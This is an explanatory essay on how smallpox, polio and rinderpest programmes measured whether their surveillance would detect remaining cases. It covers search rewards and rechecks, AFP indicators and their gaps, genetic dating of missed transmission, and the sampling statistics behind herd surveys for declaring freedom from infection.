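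A register depends on people reporting cases, and health officials often had good reasons not to. In parts of India, the authorities took a reported case as evidence that the local health officer had vaccinated badly, and might transfer him as punishment. Indonesian officials also suppressed information about cases for fear of punishment, which is why Indonesia first came up with the idea of paying a reward for reporting them. The reward changed the incentives inside the health service, because if an officer withheld a report, a junior colleague could go over his head and collect the money.

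The rewards grew as cases became rarer. India offered 10 rupees early in its campaign, 100 by the end of 1974 and 1,000 (about US$100) from July 1975. In 1978 WHO offered US$1,000 to the first person anywhere to report an active, laboratory-confirmed case caught from another person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms, so WHO never paid the reward.

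An unclaimed reward is stronger evidence that no cases remain when more people know about it. Search teams therefore asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward and how much it was worth. The amount kept changing, so a villager who named last year's figure had probably not seen a searcher or a poster since then.

Pakistan went further by paying for internal controls as well as smallpox cases. From November 1975, it offered 1,000 rupees for an active smallpox case and 100 rupees to any health worker who found a child with pockmarks from a smallpox-like illness after October 1974. For its January 1976 search, it also paid 1 rupee for each chickenpox case that a searcher visited and recorded. This gave searchers a reason to search even though they were very unlikely to find smallpox.

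Paying searchers could also encourage false rumours. In 1977 the Somali army and an allied guerrilla movement overran the Ogaden, a desert region of Ethiopia, and searchers there stopped receiving pay from the Ethiopian programme. WHO re-hired many of them from the Somali side, and they sent in 219 rumours of smallpox. *The Completion of Global Certification* says that the number was "almost certainly exaggerated", because reporting possible cases kept the searchers in work. False rumours waste investigators' time, but they are a much less serious problem for certification than unreported cases.

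### Checking the searchers in India and Somalia

After each search, assessment teams went back to a random selection of the places that searchers said they had visited. They covered up to 10% of these places each month and asked people whether they had seen a searcher. India's three final country-wide searches were the largest use of this system:

| | Autumn 1975 | Spring 1976 | Autumn 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
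| Villages searched | 604,459 | 682,151 | 668,332 |
| Staff | 124,649 | 142,176 | 152,441 |
| Chickenpox cases found | 29,682 | 379,297 | 41,485 |
| Smallpox cases found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Villages rechecked | 71,504 | 81,686 | 107,409 |
| Rechecked villages that searchers had really visited | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Households that knew of the reward | 73% | 80% | 83% |

In the autumn of 1976, the records showed that searchers had covered 99% of the country's villages. When assessors rechecked villages, they found that searchers had not visited about 3% of them. Within the villages, 86% of households had seen a searcher. The search was very good, but it missed roughly one household in seven, which the records alone would not have shown.

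A searcher could also visit every house and fail to recognise smallpox. The chickenpox row is better evidence of how well the searchers did their work. They found nearly 380,000 cases in the spring of 1976, when chickenpox is most common in India, and far fewer in the two autumns. Searchers who made up their reports would have been unlikely to match the season so well. In all of 1976, the registers recorded 1.95 million cases of fever with a rash. Experienced supervisors examined them all and found no smallpox.

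The assessors in India worked for the same national programme as the searchers, which gave them some reason to be lenient. Pakistan reduced this problem in 1976 by sending teams from one province to assess another. India's assessors did report failures, though. Even if their figures were somewhat too favourable, the chickenpox cases showed that the searchers could find a disease with a rash.

Somalia kept about 1,600 staff searching after its last smallpox case. They searched the country six times in 1978 and either two or three times in 1979 (the official history gives both figures). They investigated 19,623 cases of fever with a rash in 1978 and 11,576 in the first nine months of 1979, and none was smallpox. Assessors interviewed nomads separately because searchers were most likely to miss them. In the second quarter of 1979, 78% of settled households and 74% of nomadic ones had seen a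 searcher, a small difference given that nomads rarely had any contact with health services.

The Ogaden remained the weakest part of the search. Smallpox had persisted just across the border in southern Somalia until October 1977, and the fighting kept the Ethiopian programme out from July 1977 until March 1978. In November 1977, the guerrillas agreed to let WHO staff in, and Mohamed El Naggar, a WHO epidemiologist whom local people already knew, supervised a search of 33,000 houses in the two most worrying districts. An independent check found that searchers had visited 94.6% of the houses, but only 51% of households knew about the reward.

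Laboratories tested 151 Ogaden specimens from this period and saw a few poxvirus particles in four of them. Two grew vaccinia. Surveillance workers had been using old vaccination needles to loosen scabs, which probably explains the contamination. The other two grew nothing. An epidemiologist traced the source of one and concluded that the illness was definitely not smallpox. Nobody could reinvestigate the patient behind the last specimen, which a worker had collected in July 1977 in El Kere, the district where Ethiopia had recorded its final case. The main reason to think this patient did not have smallpox, or at least did not pass it on, is that searchers kept looking in El Kere until March 1978 and found no cases. This evidence would be much weaker if nobody had checked whether the searchers visited the houses.

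## Measuring whether surveillance would have noticed

India could check its smallpox searches by sending assessors back to the same villages, because each search lasted only a few weeks. The polio programme has to keep looking for cases in nearly every country for decades, and it mostly waits for paralysed children to reach a clinic. It judges this surveillance by a few numbers that health ministries can calculate from routine records. Veterinary services used similar numbers for rinderpest.

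### From the clinic to the laboratory

The programme asks health workers to report every child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis (AFP), a sudden weakness that leaves a limb limp. Polio causes AFP, but so do Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and several other viral infections. Health workers don't have to recognise polio, because a laboratory tests every reported child for poliovirus.

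Suppose a four-year-old girl in Pakistan suddenly can't move her left leg, and her parents take her to a hospital. The hospital should report her to the district health office. If it doesn't, polio staff may still find her, because they regularly visit selected hospitals and clinics and search the patient registers for unreported cases. They sign each register they review, according to *Understanding barriers to stool adequacy*, an assessment of 12 Pakistani districts.

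A surveillance officer then collects two stool samples, at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of the paralysis. Children shed most virus early in the illness and don't shed it in every stool, so a single or late sample can easily be negative even if the child has polio. The samples travel in a cold box to one of 144 WHO-accredited laboratories, where staff try to grow virus from the samples in cultured cells. If poliovirus grows, they sequence part of its genome to find its closest known relatives.

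A negative result is weak evidence if the samples were late, or leaked or dried out on the way. Health workers then examine the child again after 60 days, because polio could be causing any remaining paralysis, as *Safety of nOPV2 administered during a supplementary immunisation activity in Uganda, 2022* explains. Some cases are classified as "polio-compatible", meaning experts could neither confirm polio nor rule it out. WHO (2026) counted nine of these worldwide between January and 21 July 2026, half as many as in the same period of 2025.

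Tests can miss poliovirus even when the samples are good. In April 2026 a child in Afghanistan's Kunar province became paralysed but tested negative, and health workers identified the case only by testing a close contact, according to Amu TV's *WHO reports two new polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026).

### Counting paralysis that is not polio

Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) has causes other than polio, so a country without polio should still find children with AFP. If it reports none, its health workers have probably stopped looking. Greece has been officially free of polio since 2002 but still counts AFP cases to measure how well it can detect the disease, according to *Surveillance of Acute Flaccid Paralysis (AFP) in Greece*.

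This is like searching for chickenpox to test smallpox surveillance, but it tests more of the system. A child with Guillain-Barré syndrome goes through the same clinics as a child with polio, and the same people collect, transport and test the samples. The main step these cases can't test is growing poliovirus from a sample that contains it.

The programme's main measure is the non-polio AFP rate, the number of non-polio AFP cases a year per 100,000 children under 15. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) gives the current thresholds. A country should find at least 2 cases per 100,000 children, up from an earlier benchmark of 1. It should also collect adequate stool samples (two that meet the conditions above) from at least 80% of children with AFP.

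Polio programs can check their sewage sampling by how often it detects enteroviruses, a large group that includes poliovirus and many common, mostly harmless viruses. A town's sewage should usually contain some, so if tests at a site rarely detect any, something is probably wrong with how staff collect or test the samples. The standard is for more than 80% of a country's sampling sites to detect an enterovirus in more than half of their samples. Only 10 of 28 high-risk countries met it in 2024, compared with 12 of 27 in 2023.

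Paralysis surveillance looks much better. In 2024, 25 of the 28 countries met both of its thresholds nationally, including these five:

| Country, 2024 | Non-polio AFP rate | Areas with a rate of at least 2 | Adequate stools nationally | Areas with at least 80% adequate stools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 31.2 | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Pakistan | 25.3 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Nigeria | 14.9 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
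| Chad | 12.9 | 100% | 86% | 70% |
| Sudan | 2.7 | 74% | 85% | 68% |

### What a good score leaves out

The non-polio AFP rate counts the paralysed children whom health workers found. Nobody knows how many there really were, so the rate can't show what share were found. Sudan's rate of 2.7 passes the threshold of 2, but neighbouring Chad found almost five times as many cases per child. If paralysis is as common in Sudan as in Chad, Sudan is finding only about a fifth of its cases. The true rates may differ, and some of Chad's cases may not be real AFP. Even so, a country can pass while missing most paralysed children, so passing shows only that its surveillance works to some extent.

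The rate is also unreliable for small populations. At 2 cases per 100,000, a district with 50,000 children should find one case a year on average. If cases occur at random and the expected number is m, the probability of finding none is e⁻ᵐ, so even good surveillance would find no cases in about 37% of years. The district would need 150,000 children, or three years of data, to reduce that chance to 5%.

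Manyanga, Byabamazima and colleagues (2025), in *Updates on the polio surveillance action plan's key performance indicators*, analysed 18,078 AFP cases from East and Southern Africa in 2022 and 2023. They left out Seychelles because it had reported none. Seychelles has roughly 25,000 children under 15, so at the threshold rate it would have one case in two years on average, and about a 37% chance of having none.

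A national average can also hide an area with no surveillance. Suppose a state has 2 million children, of whom 300,000 live where no health worker can go. If surveillance finds 10 cases per 100,000 among the other 1.7 million, the state reports 170 cases and a rate of 8.5 per 100,000, more than four times the threshold. If officials leave the 300,000 out of the population figure, the rate rises to 10.

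Both thresholds concern only children who become paralysed, so surveillance can work as designed and still give a poor picture of where the virus is. Wild type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects who have no immunity. If health services find 80% of paralysed children and get adequate stools from 80% of those, they properly test 64% of polio cases, or about one for every 310 infections. Pakistan's AFP rate in 2023 and 2024 was more than ten times the threshold, and it had only 14 cases between January 2023 and June 2024. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, by Mbaeyi, ul Haq and colleagues, nevertheless describes widespread transmission in the same period.

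### Eight indicators for rinderpest

Rinderpest had already come back once after a campaign that seemed to have succeeded. In the 1960s, an international project called JP 15 brought the disease under control in Africa, but the virus survived undetected in a few places. In late 1978 it began to spread again, and it eventually reached the whole continent. *Performance indicators for rinderpest surveillance* (2001) attributes this resurgence largely to poor surveillance that missed the last infected places and detected the new outbreaks too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the guide because its joint division with FAO helped veterinary laboratories with diagnostic tests.

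The guide adapts the approach used for polio, with the stomatitis–enteritis complex in place of AFP. This is a group of cattle diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, that resemble rinderpest because they cause mouth sores and diarrhoea. Every African country has some of them. According to the guide, field staff should find as many outbreaks of any infectious disease as they can, particularly those with mouth sores and diarrhoea. Disease surveillance is "not designed to detect rinderpest", the guide states, and laboratories should work out the causes of the outbreaks that field staff find.

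It sets eight indicators, each with a deadline:

| Part of the system | What officials count |
|---|---|
| Routine reporting | Share of districts that send monthly reports within 30 days, for at least 10 months of the year |
| Active searching | Share of districts that teams have searched, with results within 90 days |
| Stomatitis–enteritis reports | Reports that reach headquarters within 30 days, per 100,000 animals |
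| Outbreak investigation | Reports that a veterinary professional fully investigates within 7 days, per 100,000 animals |
| First laboratory tests | Cases with preliminary results within 3 days of the samples' arrival, per 100,000 animals |
| Final diagnosis | Cases in which a laboratory identifies the disease within 60 days, per 100,000 animals |
| Blood surveys of livestock | Samples with results within 120 days of collection, relative to the animal population |
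| Blood surveys of wildlife | Samples with results within 90 days of collection, per 1,000 animals |

At least 80% of districts had to report every month. The indicators and random surveys of herds were supposed to show that a country would detect rinderpest with 95% confidence if it affected 1% of the population.

The rinderpest system was stricter than polio's about closing cases. The polio programme only needs to know that a paralysed child doesn't have polio. It doesn't go on to identify the real cause, as Badizadegan and Thompson (2025) note in *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*. For rinderpest, a negative test wasn't enough. A laboratory had to find another disease that explained the outbreak, or follow its negative virus tests with repeated blood tests that also pointed away from rinderpest. Otherwise the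 outbreak remained classified as "rinderpest compatible", as did every outbreak that nobody had investigated, so veterinary services couldn't improve their record by neglecting suspicious cases. The guide was this strict because teams had recently needed several investigations to confirm some real outbreaks of rinderpest.

The rinderpest system lacked the greatest strength of polio surveillance, a single minimum rate for every country. Each veterinary service instead had to work out how common stomatitis–enteritis normally was in its own herds. According to the guide, most African countries probably lacked up-to-date figures and would have to set a reasonable target from whatever data they had. A country that had always overlooked these diseases could easily set a low target and then meet it.

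### Borno, Chad and Sudan

In 2016 surveillance found wild type 1 poliovirus in Borno, a state in north-east Nigeria, almost two years after the country's previous case. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018), in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, report that the virus probably came from a lineage last seen in Borno in 2013. The previous case, in 2014, belonged to a different lineage, so this one had spread undetected for about three years. Certification then required three years without a detection, and Nigeria would have met that requirement if the lineage had stayed hidden for roughly another year.

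Conflict had closed parts of Borno to vaccinators and surveillance staff for several years. The surrounding population had good surveillance and fairly high immunity, making this a real case of the imaginary state with 300,000 unreachable children. Everyone knew about the closed areas, as the programme's critics could reasonably say, but a known gap can still be given too little weight. One statistical analysis, using its most cautious assumptions, had put the probability that Africa was free of wild poliovirus at 93% if no new case appeared by the end of 2015.

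Type 3 poliovirus reappeared in Chad and Sudan in 2004 after an earlier and much longer silence, with no reported case for seven calendar years, from 1997 to 2003 (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019, *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*). Type 3 paralyses only about one in 1,000 of the non-immune people it infects, so each case can represent five times as many infections as a type 1 case. This makes long silences more likely, but seven years is hard to explain unless surveillance was also missing paralysed children.

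Kalkowska and colleagues point out that every documented case of prolonged undetected spread occurred where surveillance probably had gaps. This is some reassurance for places with good surveillance, but it would be more reassuring if someone had identified the gaps beforehand each time, because it is easy to conclude that surveillance was poor after a hidden virus turns up. In Borno, at least, the closed areas were known before the virus was found.

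### How laboratories date missed transmission

Investigators could tell that the Borno virus had been spreading for years because poliovirus mutates at a fairly steady rate. Laboratories compare the gene for VP1, a protein in the virus's outer shell. This gene is about 900 genetic letters long, and roughly 1% of them, or nine letters, change each year. If a new virus differs by 27 letters from one sequenced earlier, about three years of mutation separate them.

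Those three years are the length of the missed transmission only if the new virus descends directly from the earlier one. Often the two are more like cousins, and both have changed since their last common ancestor. Let D be the difference between them as a percentage, r the percentage change per year, T₁ and T₂ the dates of the two samples, and A the date of the common ancestor. Then:

D = r × [(T₁ − A) + (T₂ − A)]

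Suppose laboratories collected the samples in January 2013 and January 2016 and found a 5% difference. With r = 1, the two branches total five years, so the common ancestor dates to January 2012. The line that led to the 2016 virus had therefore spread unseen for four years, a year longer than the gap between the samples.

The programme calls a virus an orphan if it differs by 1.5% or more from its closest known relative, which corresponds to about 18 months of missed transmission. Mutations occur at random, so the estimate is rough. Fourteen differences, just over 1.5%, could have taken anywhere from ten months to two and a half years to build up. When Kalkowska and colleagues wrote in 2018, surveillance was still occasionally finding orphan viruses in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

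An orphan is better evidence of poor surveillance than a low AFP rate, because it shows that chains of infection went undetected and doesn't depend on a guess about how common paralysis from other causes is. But it doesn't show where they went undetected, since the virus may have spent most of that time in another district or across a border. Orphans also reveal only the failures that end in a detection, because if surveillance misses a chain from beginning to end, there is no virus to sequence.

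A commission can therefore learn more from the known viruses as a group. If each virus found in the last year of transmission was closely related to one found a few months earlier, surveillance was detecting the chains of transmission regularly, and a chain that suddenly disappears from the data is more likely to have died out. If many were orphans, with no close relative among the earlier samples, a disappearance is much weaker evidence that the chain has ended.

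### Looking inside the gaps

The most obvious way to find gaps hidden by national averages is to calculate the indicators for smaller areas. Whitmire and colleagues found that 25 of the 28 high-risk countries met both paralysis thresholds nationally in 2024, but only 15 met both in at least 80% of their provinces or equivalent areas. Across all 28 countries, 389 of 499 areas met both, up from 358 of 517 in 2023. Sudan met both thresholds nationally in 2024, even though more than a quarter of its areas fell short on the AFP rate and nearly a third on stool samples.

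Measuring surveillance by district reveals more gaps but makes the problem of small numbers worse. A district with 50,000 children may report no cases because its surveillance has collapsed or because no cases occurred that year. Health workers have to go there to find out which. They can search hospital records and ask families about children whose paralysis was never reported. Polio often leaves a lasting limp, so this search can find older cases, as pockmarks revealed old smallpox, but a stool sample taken years later can't confirm the cause.

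These methods still require access. For the closed parts of Borno, the programme used satellite images to estimate how many people remained and recruited informants who lived there. It also took stool samples from healthy children who had recently left. These samples can reveal infections without symptoms, but people who manage to leave may differ from those who stay. If the virus survives in villages that nobody can leave, negative samples from the edge of the closed area are weak evidence that it is gone.

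Independent assessors can weigh all this together. In May 2024 a team reviewed the outbreak that caused cases in Malawi and Mozambique, and found no evidence that wild poliovirus was still spreading. Only about 73% of Mozambique's areas collected enough adequate stool samples in 2023, so a mechanical rule based on local indicators would have counted against Mozambique, but the assessors also considered the quality of the outbreak response and the pattern of cases. Their verdict has held so far, with no further wild polio cases in either country as of July 2026.

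### Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2025 and 2026

The latest published surveillance indicators for Pakistan and Afghanistan, which cover 2024, are among the best in the world. Both countries find paralysed children at more than ten times the minimum rate, and every province or equivalent area meets the target for stool samples. Yet poliovirus was spreading widely that year, and 38% of Pakistan's sewage samples and 22% of Afghanistan's tested positive. Pakistan found roughly five times as many positive samples as in 2023, despite testing about a quarter fewer.

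Neither paralysis threshold measures how long samples wait to be tested, a weakness that became clear in late 2025. A border closure that October cut Afghanistan off from the laboratory in Islamabad, and samples waited for months. WHO's bulletin of 28 December 2025 gave Afghanistan nine cases for the year. Later bulletins raised the 2025 count to 16 on 22 February 2026, 20 on 8 March and 21 on 15 March, so the December count had missed more than half of the year's known cases. Afghanistan had reported 25 cases in 2024, so the December count showed a fall of 64% when the real fall was 16%.

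Six of the late cases came from one district, Bermel in Paktika province. The first three children became paralysed between 6 and 10 October, and their cases appeared in the bulletin more than four months later. By then the virus could have passed through several more generations of infection, while vaccinators relying on the official figures had no reason to go to Bermel.

By July 2026 the delays were less severe, at least for the region as a whole. On 21 July, WHO listed 2,349 AFP cases in its Eastern Mediterranean Region, which includes both countries, as awaiting final classification, and 457 of them had waited more than 90 days. In the Western Pacific, 1,096 of 1,943 pending cases had waited that long, so long delays aren't confined to countries with wild polio.

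Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reported in February 2026 that performance still varied within provinces in parts of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Quetta and Karachi, and that both countries were working to close gaps in surveillance. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have banned house-to-house vaccination since September 2024, according to VOA. The ban may also weaken surveillance, because vaccinators who visit every home might notice a paralysed child whom nobody took to a clinic.

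Surveillance also seems to have weakened elsewhere. WHO's polio transition report for the third quarter of 2025 covers countries that are moving polio work into their ordinary health services. Among its priority countries, the number that met the AFP threshold fell from 18 to 13 between December 2024 and June 2025. Worldwide, health workers reported about 48,000 AFP cases by 21 July 2026, 14% fewer than at the same point in 2025. Fewer children may have become paralysed, but less careful searching could also explain a fall of that size.

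The programme does track laboratory delays, but separately from its two main indicators, according to *Community-Based Surveillance of Acute Flaccid Paralysis*. Afghanistan could therefore have met both paralysis thresholds throughout the border closure if its samples stayed cold and eventually arrived in good condition. The rinderpest guide dealt with delays better, at least for blood surveys, because a sample counted only if officials had the result within 120 days of collection.

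## Sampling herds to show freedom from rinderpest

Cattle that survive rinderpest carry antibodies against it for the rest of their lives. A blood test can therefore reveal an infection that nobody noticed, much as a pockmark could reveal an old case of smallpox. A veterinary service can't test every cow in a country, so it has to test a sample and decide how much the absence of antibodies in that sample proves about the rest.

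### The pathway from vaccination to freedom

When JP 15, the African campaign of the 1960s and 1970s, wound down, it had no plan for the period after outbreaks stopped. Many countries simply kept vaccinating every year, some of them long after the virus had gone, as described by Roeder and Rich (2009), in *The Global Effort to Eradicate Rinderpest*. In 1989 the World Organisation for Animal Health (then OIE) brought experts together in Paris to work out how a country could stop vaccinating and prove that it was free. Their recommendations became known as the OIE Pathway, which had three stages:

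| Stage | Who declared it | Time without clinical disease | Vaccination | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional freedom from rinderpest | The country itself | At least 2 years | Stops by the date of the declaration | A veterinary service that investigates suspicious illness, reports it and controls the borders |
| Freedom from rinderpest disease | OIE | At least 5 years | None for at least 3 years | Surveillance good enough to detect sick animals, with field and laboratory work on every suspicious case |
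| Freedom from rinderpest infection | OIE | At least 6 years | None for at least 4 years | Two years of blood surveys of cattle and other livestock, and investigation of wildlife |

The last row shows six and four years because a country had to be free from disease for at least a year before OIE could declare it free from infection.

Rinderpest certification needed separate stages for disease and infection, because sheep, goats and antelopes often had no obvious symptoms, and some strains made cattle only slightly ill. A country could therefore go five years without a recognised case while the virus was still spreading. Smallpox certification did not need separate stages, because people who caught smallpox without noticeable illness did not spread it. Under the rules in the IAEA's guide, the OIE could declare part of a country free from disease, but it could declare only a whole country free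 from infection.

Governments had a financial reason to start on the pathway. Pakistan's cattle exports to the Middle East rose dramatically after it declared provisional freedom and importers lifted a ban. It is a little worrying that countries declared provisional freedom themselves, since it was the stage with the weakest evidence. But a government that did so had to stop vaccinating, so if it was wrong, its own cattle would gradually lose their protection.

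Countries that had long been free of rinderpest could qualify separately, based on their history. Under the older rules, a country qualified as free from infection after ten years without vaccination or any evidence of the virus. By 2007, OIE's *Surveillance for rinderpest* required 25 years, with adequate surveillance for at least the last ten. These countries did not need a special blood survey. After 25 years without vaccine, almost none of their cattle would have been immune, and rinderpest could kill most of a herd without immunity, so farmers would have been very likely to notice it.

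OIE also shortened the main route in 2007, so that a country could apply once, with evidence from two years of surveillance, instead of going through three stages over six years or more. This reduction in the standard mattered less in practice than it might seem, because nobody had confirmed an outbreak anywhere since 2001, and OIE had concluded that most countries had stopped vaccinating long enough ago for blood surveys to work.

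### Why vaccination had to stop

The rinderpest vaccine contained weakened live virus, and laboratory tests could not distinguish the antibodies it produced from those left by an infection. This was not a problem during a vaccination campaign. When a mild strain entered northern Tanzania in 1997, veterinary services vaccinated the cattle and then tested their blood. Too few animals had antibodies, so they vaccinated again, and stopped after this second round, when more than 85% of cattle in many villages had antibodies. These results could not have helped a team searching for hidden virus in the same villages.

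Countries could get stuck vaccinating because they did not know whether the virus had gone and could not find out while vaccination continued.

Vaccination could also make the disease harder to see. According to OIE, the virus spreads more slowly where many animals are immune, and mild strains may do better there. Once vaccination stops, each year's calves grow up unprotected, and the virus may cause more obvious illness, though OIE warned that it might not. Those calves that catch it will still have antibodies that cannot have come from a vaccine.

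Survey teams therefore needed cattle born after the last vaccination. They also had to leave out animals under a year old, because calves get antibodies from their mothers' first milk. Few herders had birth records, so teams estimated age from the animals' teeth. Cattle with exactly one pair of permanent front teeth are between 21 and 36 months old, so none of them can have been vaccinated if vaccination ended at least three years earlier. OIE considered mistakes about age the most common source of error in these surveys.

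Suppose a country had its last outbreak in January 1995 and declared provisional freedom in January 1997, when it stopped vaccinating. Blood surveys could begin in January 1999, when there would be two-year-old cattle that had never been vaccinated. The country could qualify as free from disease in January 2000 and free from infection a year later.

This arrangement was risky because a country had to stop vaccinating before it could learn whether it still needed to. Some West African governments accepted this risk partly because they believed that a belt of vaccinated cattle in central Africa would keep the virus out. Roeder and Rich argue that officials managed the belt too poorly to stop the virus, and that the decline of rinderpest in Sudan protected West Africa instead.

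### How many herds and how many animals

The 2007 standard required an annual survey with a 95% probability of detecting rinderpest if it was present in 1% of herds and in 5% of the animals within an infected herd. The 1% and 5% figures are the survey's design prevalence, the level of infection it is built to detect.

To see how many herds this takes, let P be the share of herds that are infected, and suppose that a team selects herds at random and that the test never makes a mistake. Each herd it selects has a probability of 1 − P of being free. If the country has a very large number of herds, the probability that n selected herds are all free is (1 − P)ⁿ. The survey is large enough when this falls to 5%:

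(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − P)

With P = 0.01, n is 298.1, so the team needs 299 herds. With P = 0.05, it needs 59 animals in each herd. OIE rounded the number of herds to 300. (For low levels of infection, 3 divided by P gives almost the same answer.)

The number of herds in a country hardly affects how many need to be tested. A random sample of 299 herds works about as well for a million herds as for 20,000. In small populations a team can test fewer animals, because each one tested is a noticeable share of the total. If three animals in a herd of 60 have antibodies, testing 38 of the 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three.

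But testing 59 animals in a large infected herd gives only a 95% chance of detecting the infection. If 1% of herds are infected and the team detects 95% of those, only 0.95% of the herds it selects will test positive. Using 0.0095 in the formula instead of 0.01 raises the number of herds needed from 299 to 314.

That would mean more than 18,000 blood samples. OIE allowed countries to test fewer animals per herd if they tested enough extra herds to compensate, and *Guide to epidemiological surveillance for rinderpest* (1998), to which the OIE standard refers for its sampling methods, reports that choosing the right balance can greatly reduce the number of samples. The formula shows why:

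| Animals tested per herd | Chance of recognising an infected herd | Herds needed | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 95% | 314 | 18,526 |
| 30 | 79% | 380 | 11,400 |
| 15 | 54% | 557 | 8,355 |
| 5 | 23% | 1,323 | 6,615 |

Testing many animals in one herd soon becomes wasteful, because the later samples mostly confirm the earlier ones. But a team may have to drive for a day to reach the next herd, so the cheapest survey is unlikely to be the one with the fewest samples.

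The IAEA's guide set a target of 4,500 samples a year from at least 300 herds, or about 15 animals per herd. If 1% of herds were infected and only 5% of the animals in those herds had antibodies, a survey of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting rinderpest, well short of 95%. The target is easier to defend if more animals have antibodies, because at 18%, testing 15 animals would identify an infected herd 95% of the time. Rinderpest was very contagious, so in an unvaccinated herd it would probably have infected far more than 5% of animals. It is less clear that a mild strain would have done so in a herd that still had many immune animals.

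For African buffalo, the OIE expected about 99% of eligible animals in a previously infected herd to have antibodies. A team therefore needed to sample only five animals from a herd of 300, using two different tests on each because one could miss some infections. It also helped that nobody had vaccinated the buffalo.

### What a clean survey can miss

A survey that finds no antibodies does not show that no herd is infected. It shows that infection at or above the design prevalence is unlikely. Suppose a country has 10,000 herds and tests 299 of them perfectly:

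| Herds actually infected | Chance that the survey finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95% |
| 30 (0.3%) | 59% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 3% |

If only one herd were infected, the country would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000 herds to have a 95% chance of finding it. Lowering the design prevalence makes the survey larger but never removes all doubt.

Some later veterinary work states this limit openly. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, gives separate probabilities that no herd is infected and that fewer than eight are. In 2013, the European Union stopped certifying countries as free of classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, and it now certifies them as having a "negligible risk". *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised* explains that the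 EU made this change because absolute proof of freedom from the disease is not possible.

A design prevalence of 1% was good enough for rinderpest because the surveys looked for antibodies, which last, so the number of herds with signs of infection grows as the virus spreads. If the virus reached a different 0.1% of herds each month, about 2.4% would have antibodies after two years, and a survey of 299 herds would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Looking for animals that were ill on the day would not have been enough, since a virus can easily survive in far fewer than 1% of herds at a time. The two years of surveys also provided two samples. If infection stayed at 1% of herds and the teams chose new herds at random the second year, the chance of missing it both times would be 0.25%.

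Clustering can make this calculation wrong, because infected animals are usually in the same herds, and infected herds in the same areas. If 1% of herds are infected and a team samples 60 animals from each of five herds, it has 300 samples, but there is a 95% chance that none of the five herds is infected. Taking more samples from the same herds would not change that. The standard therefore counted herds and animals separately.

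If officials know that infection is clustered in certain areas, they can test fewer herds. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 herds are infected, and all 100 are among 500 herds in a remote grazing region. One herd in five there is infected, so a random sample of 14 herds from that region has about a 95% chance of including an infected one. A national survey of 299 herds would select about 15 from the region, so officials could skip the other 284. But if fighting kept them out of the region, they could test every other herd in the country and find no infection.

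OIE therefore required separate samples for each stratum, a part of the livestock population in which animals mix and herders manage them in similar ways. Officials had to choose herds at random within each stratum. If they had no list of herds, they could pick random points on a map and test the herd nearest each one, provided that herds were evenly spread. Among nomads, they could pick wells or other water points instead. Owners were not allowed to refuse testing, because those who suspect that their cattle are infected may be the most likely to refuse.

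### When a free country tests positive

In practice, survey teams often had the opposite problem from a suspiciously clean result. They found antibodies where nobody expected any.

If a blood test wrongly gives a positive result for one uninfected animal in 200, a survey of 18,526 animals from 314 herds in a country without rinderpest would produce about 93 false positives, spread over roughly 80 herds. The rinderpest test may have been much better than this, but FAO's *Application of Participatory Methods to Rinderpest epidemiology* notes that nobody had yet fully reviewed its false positives in large field surveys, and that the rate can vary from place to place. FAO concluded at the time that nobody knew whether a completely negative national survey was feasible.

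Even a correct positive result could have an innocent explanation. The team might have mistaken an older, vaccinated cow for a young one, somebody might have used leftover vaccine without permission, or a trader might have brought the animal from elsewhere. Otherwise, the virus was still there. FAO believed that all four had happened.

The OIE required countries to follow up every positive result. Investigators asked the survey team how it had judged the animals' ages, then traced the vaccine from the laboratory through each distribution point to the district. They asked herders about vaccination, illnesses and where their cattle had been. If they could not find enough vaccination to explain the antibodies, or if herders described a disease that sounded like rinderpest, investigators had to search the whole area.

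This procedure is necessary, but it makes the survey less objective than it appears from the formula. A country that wants to be declared free has an interest in finding that someone misjudged a cow's age from its teeth. If investigators dismiss half of the infected herds, a survey of 314 herds has about a 78% chance of detecting rinderpest, instead of 95%.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

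The 2007 standard called for countries to combine blood surveys with disease reports, investigations of suspicious outbreaks and active searches, but gave no method for combining them into a single probability. Martin, Cameron and Greiner published such a method, scenario-tree analysis, in the same year. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes it as the current reference method for complex surveillance systems.

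A scenario tree sets out every step needed to detect infection in one herd or animal. It branches by risk group, then by whether the herd is infected, and then by whether each detection step succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of detection for a herd of that kind.

In an invented example, a country has 8,000 settled herds and 2,000 nomadic ones. The question is whether surveillance would detect infection in ten herds, a design prevalence of 0.1%. If nomadic herds are four times as likely to be infected as settled ones, about five of the ten infected herds are settled and five are nomadic.

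Farmers report an infected settled herd 20% of the time. If they do, a vet takes usable samples half of the time, and the laboratory detects the virus in 90% of those. The chance of detecting that herd is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%. Nomads report only 4% of infected herds, which brings the chance down to 1.8%. The probability that the reports miss all ten herds is:

0.91⁵ × 0.982⁵ = 0.57

The reporting system therefore has a sensitivity of 43%.

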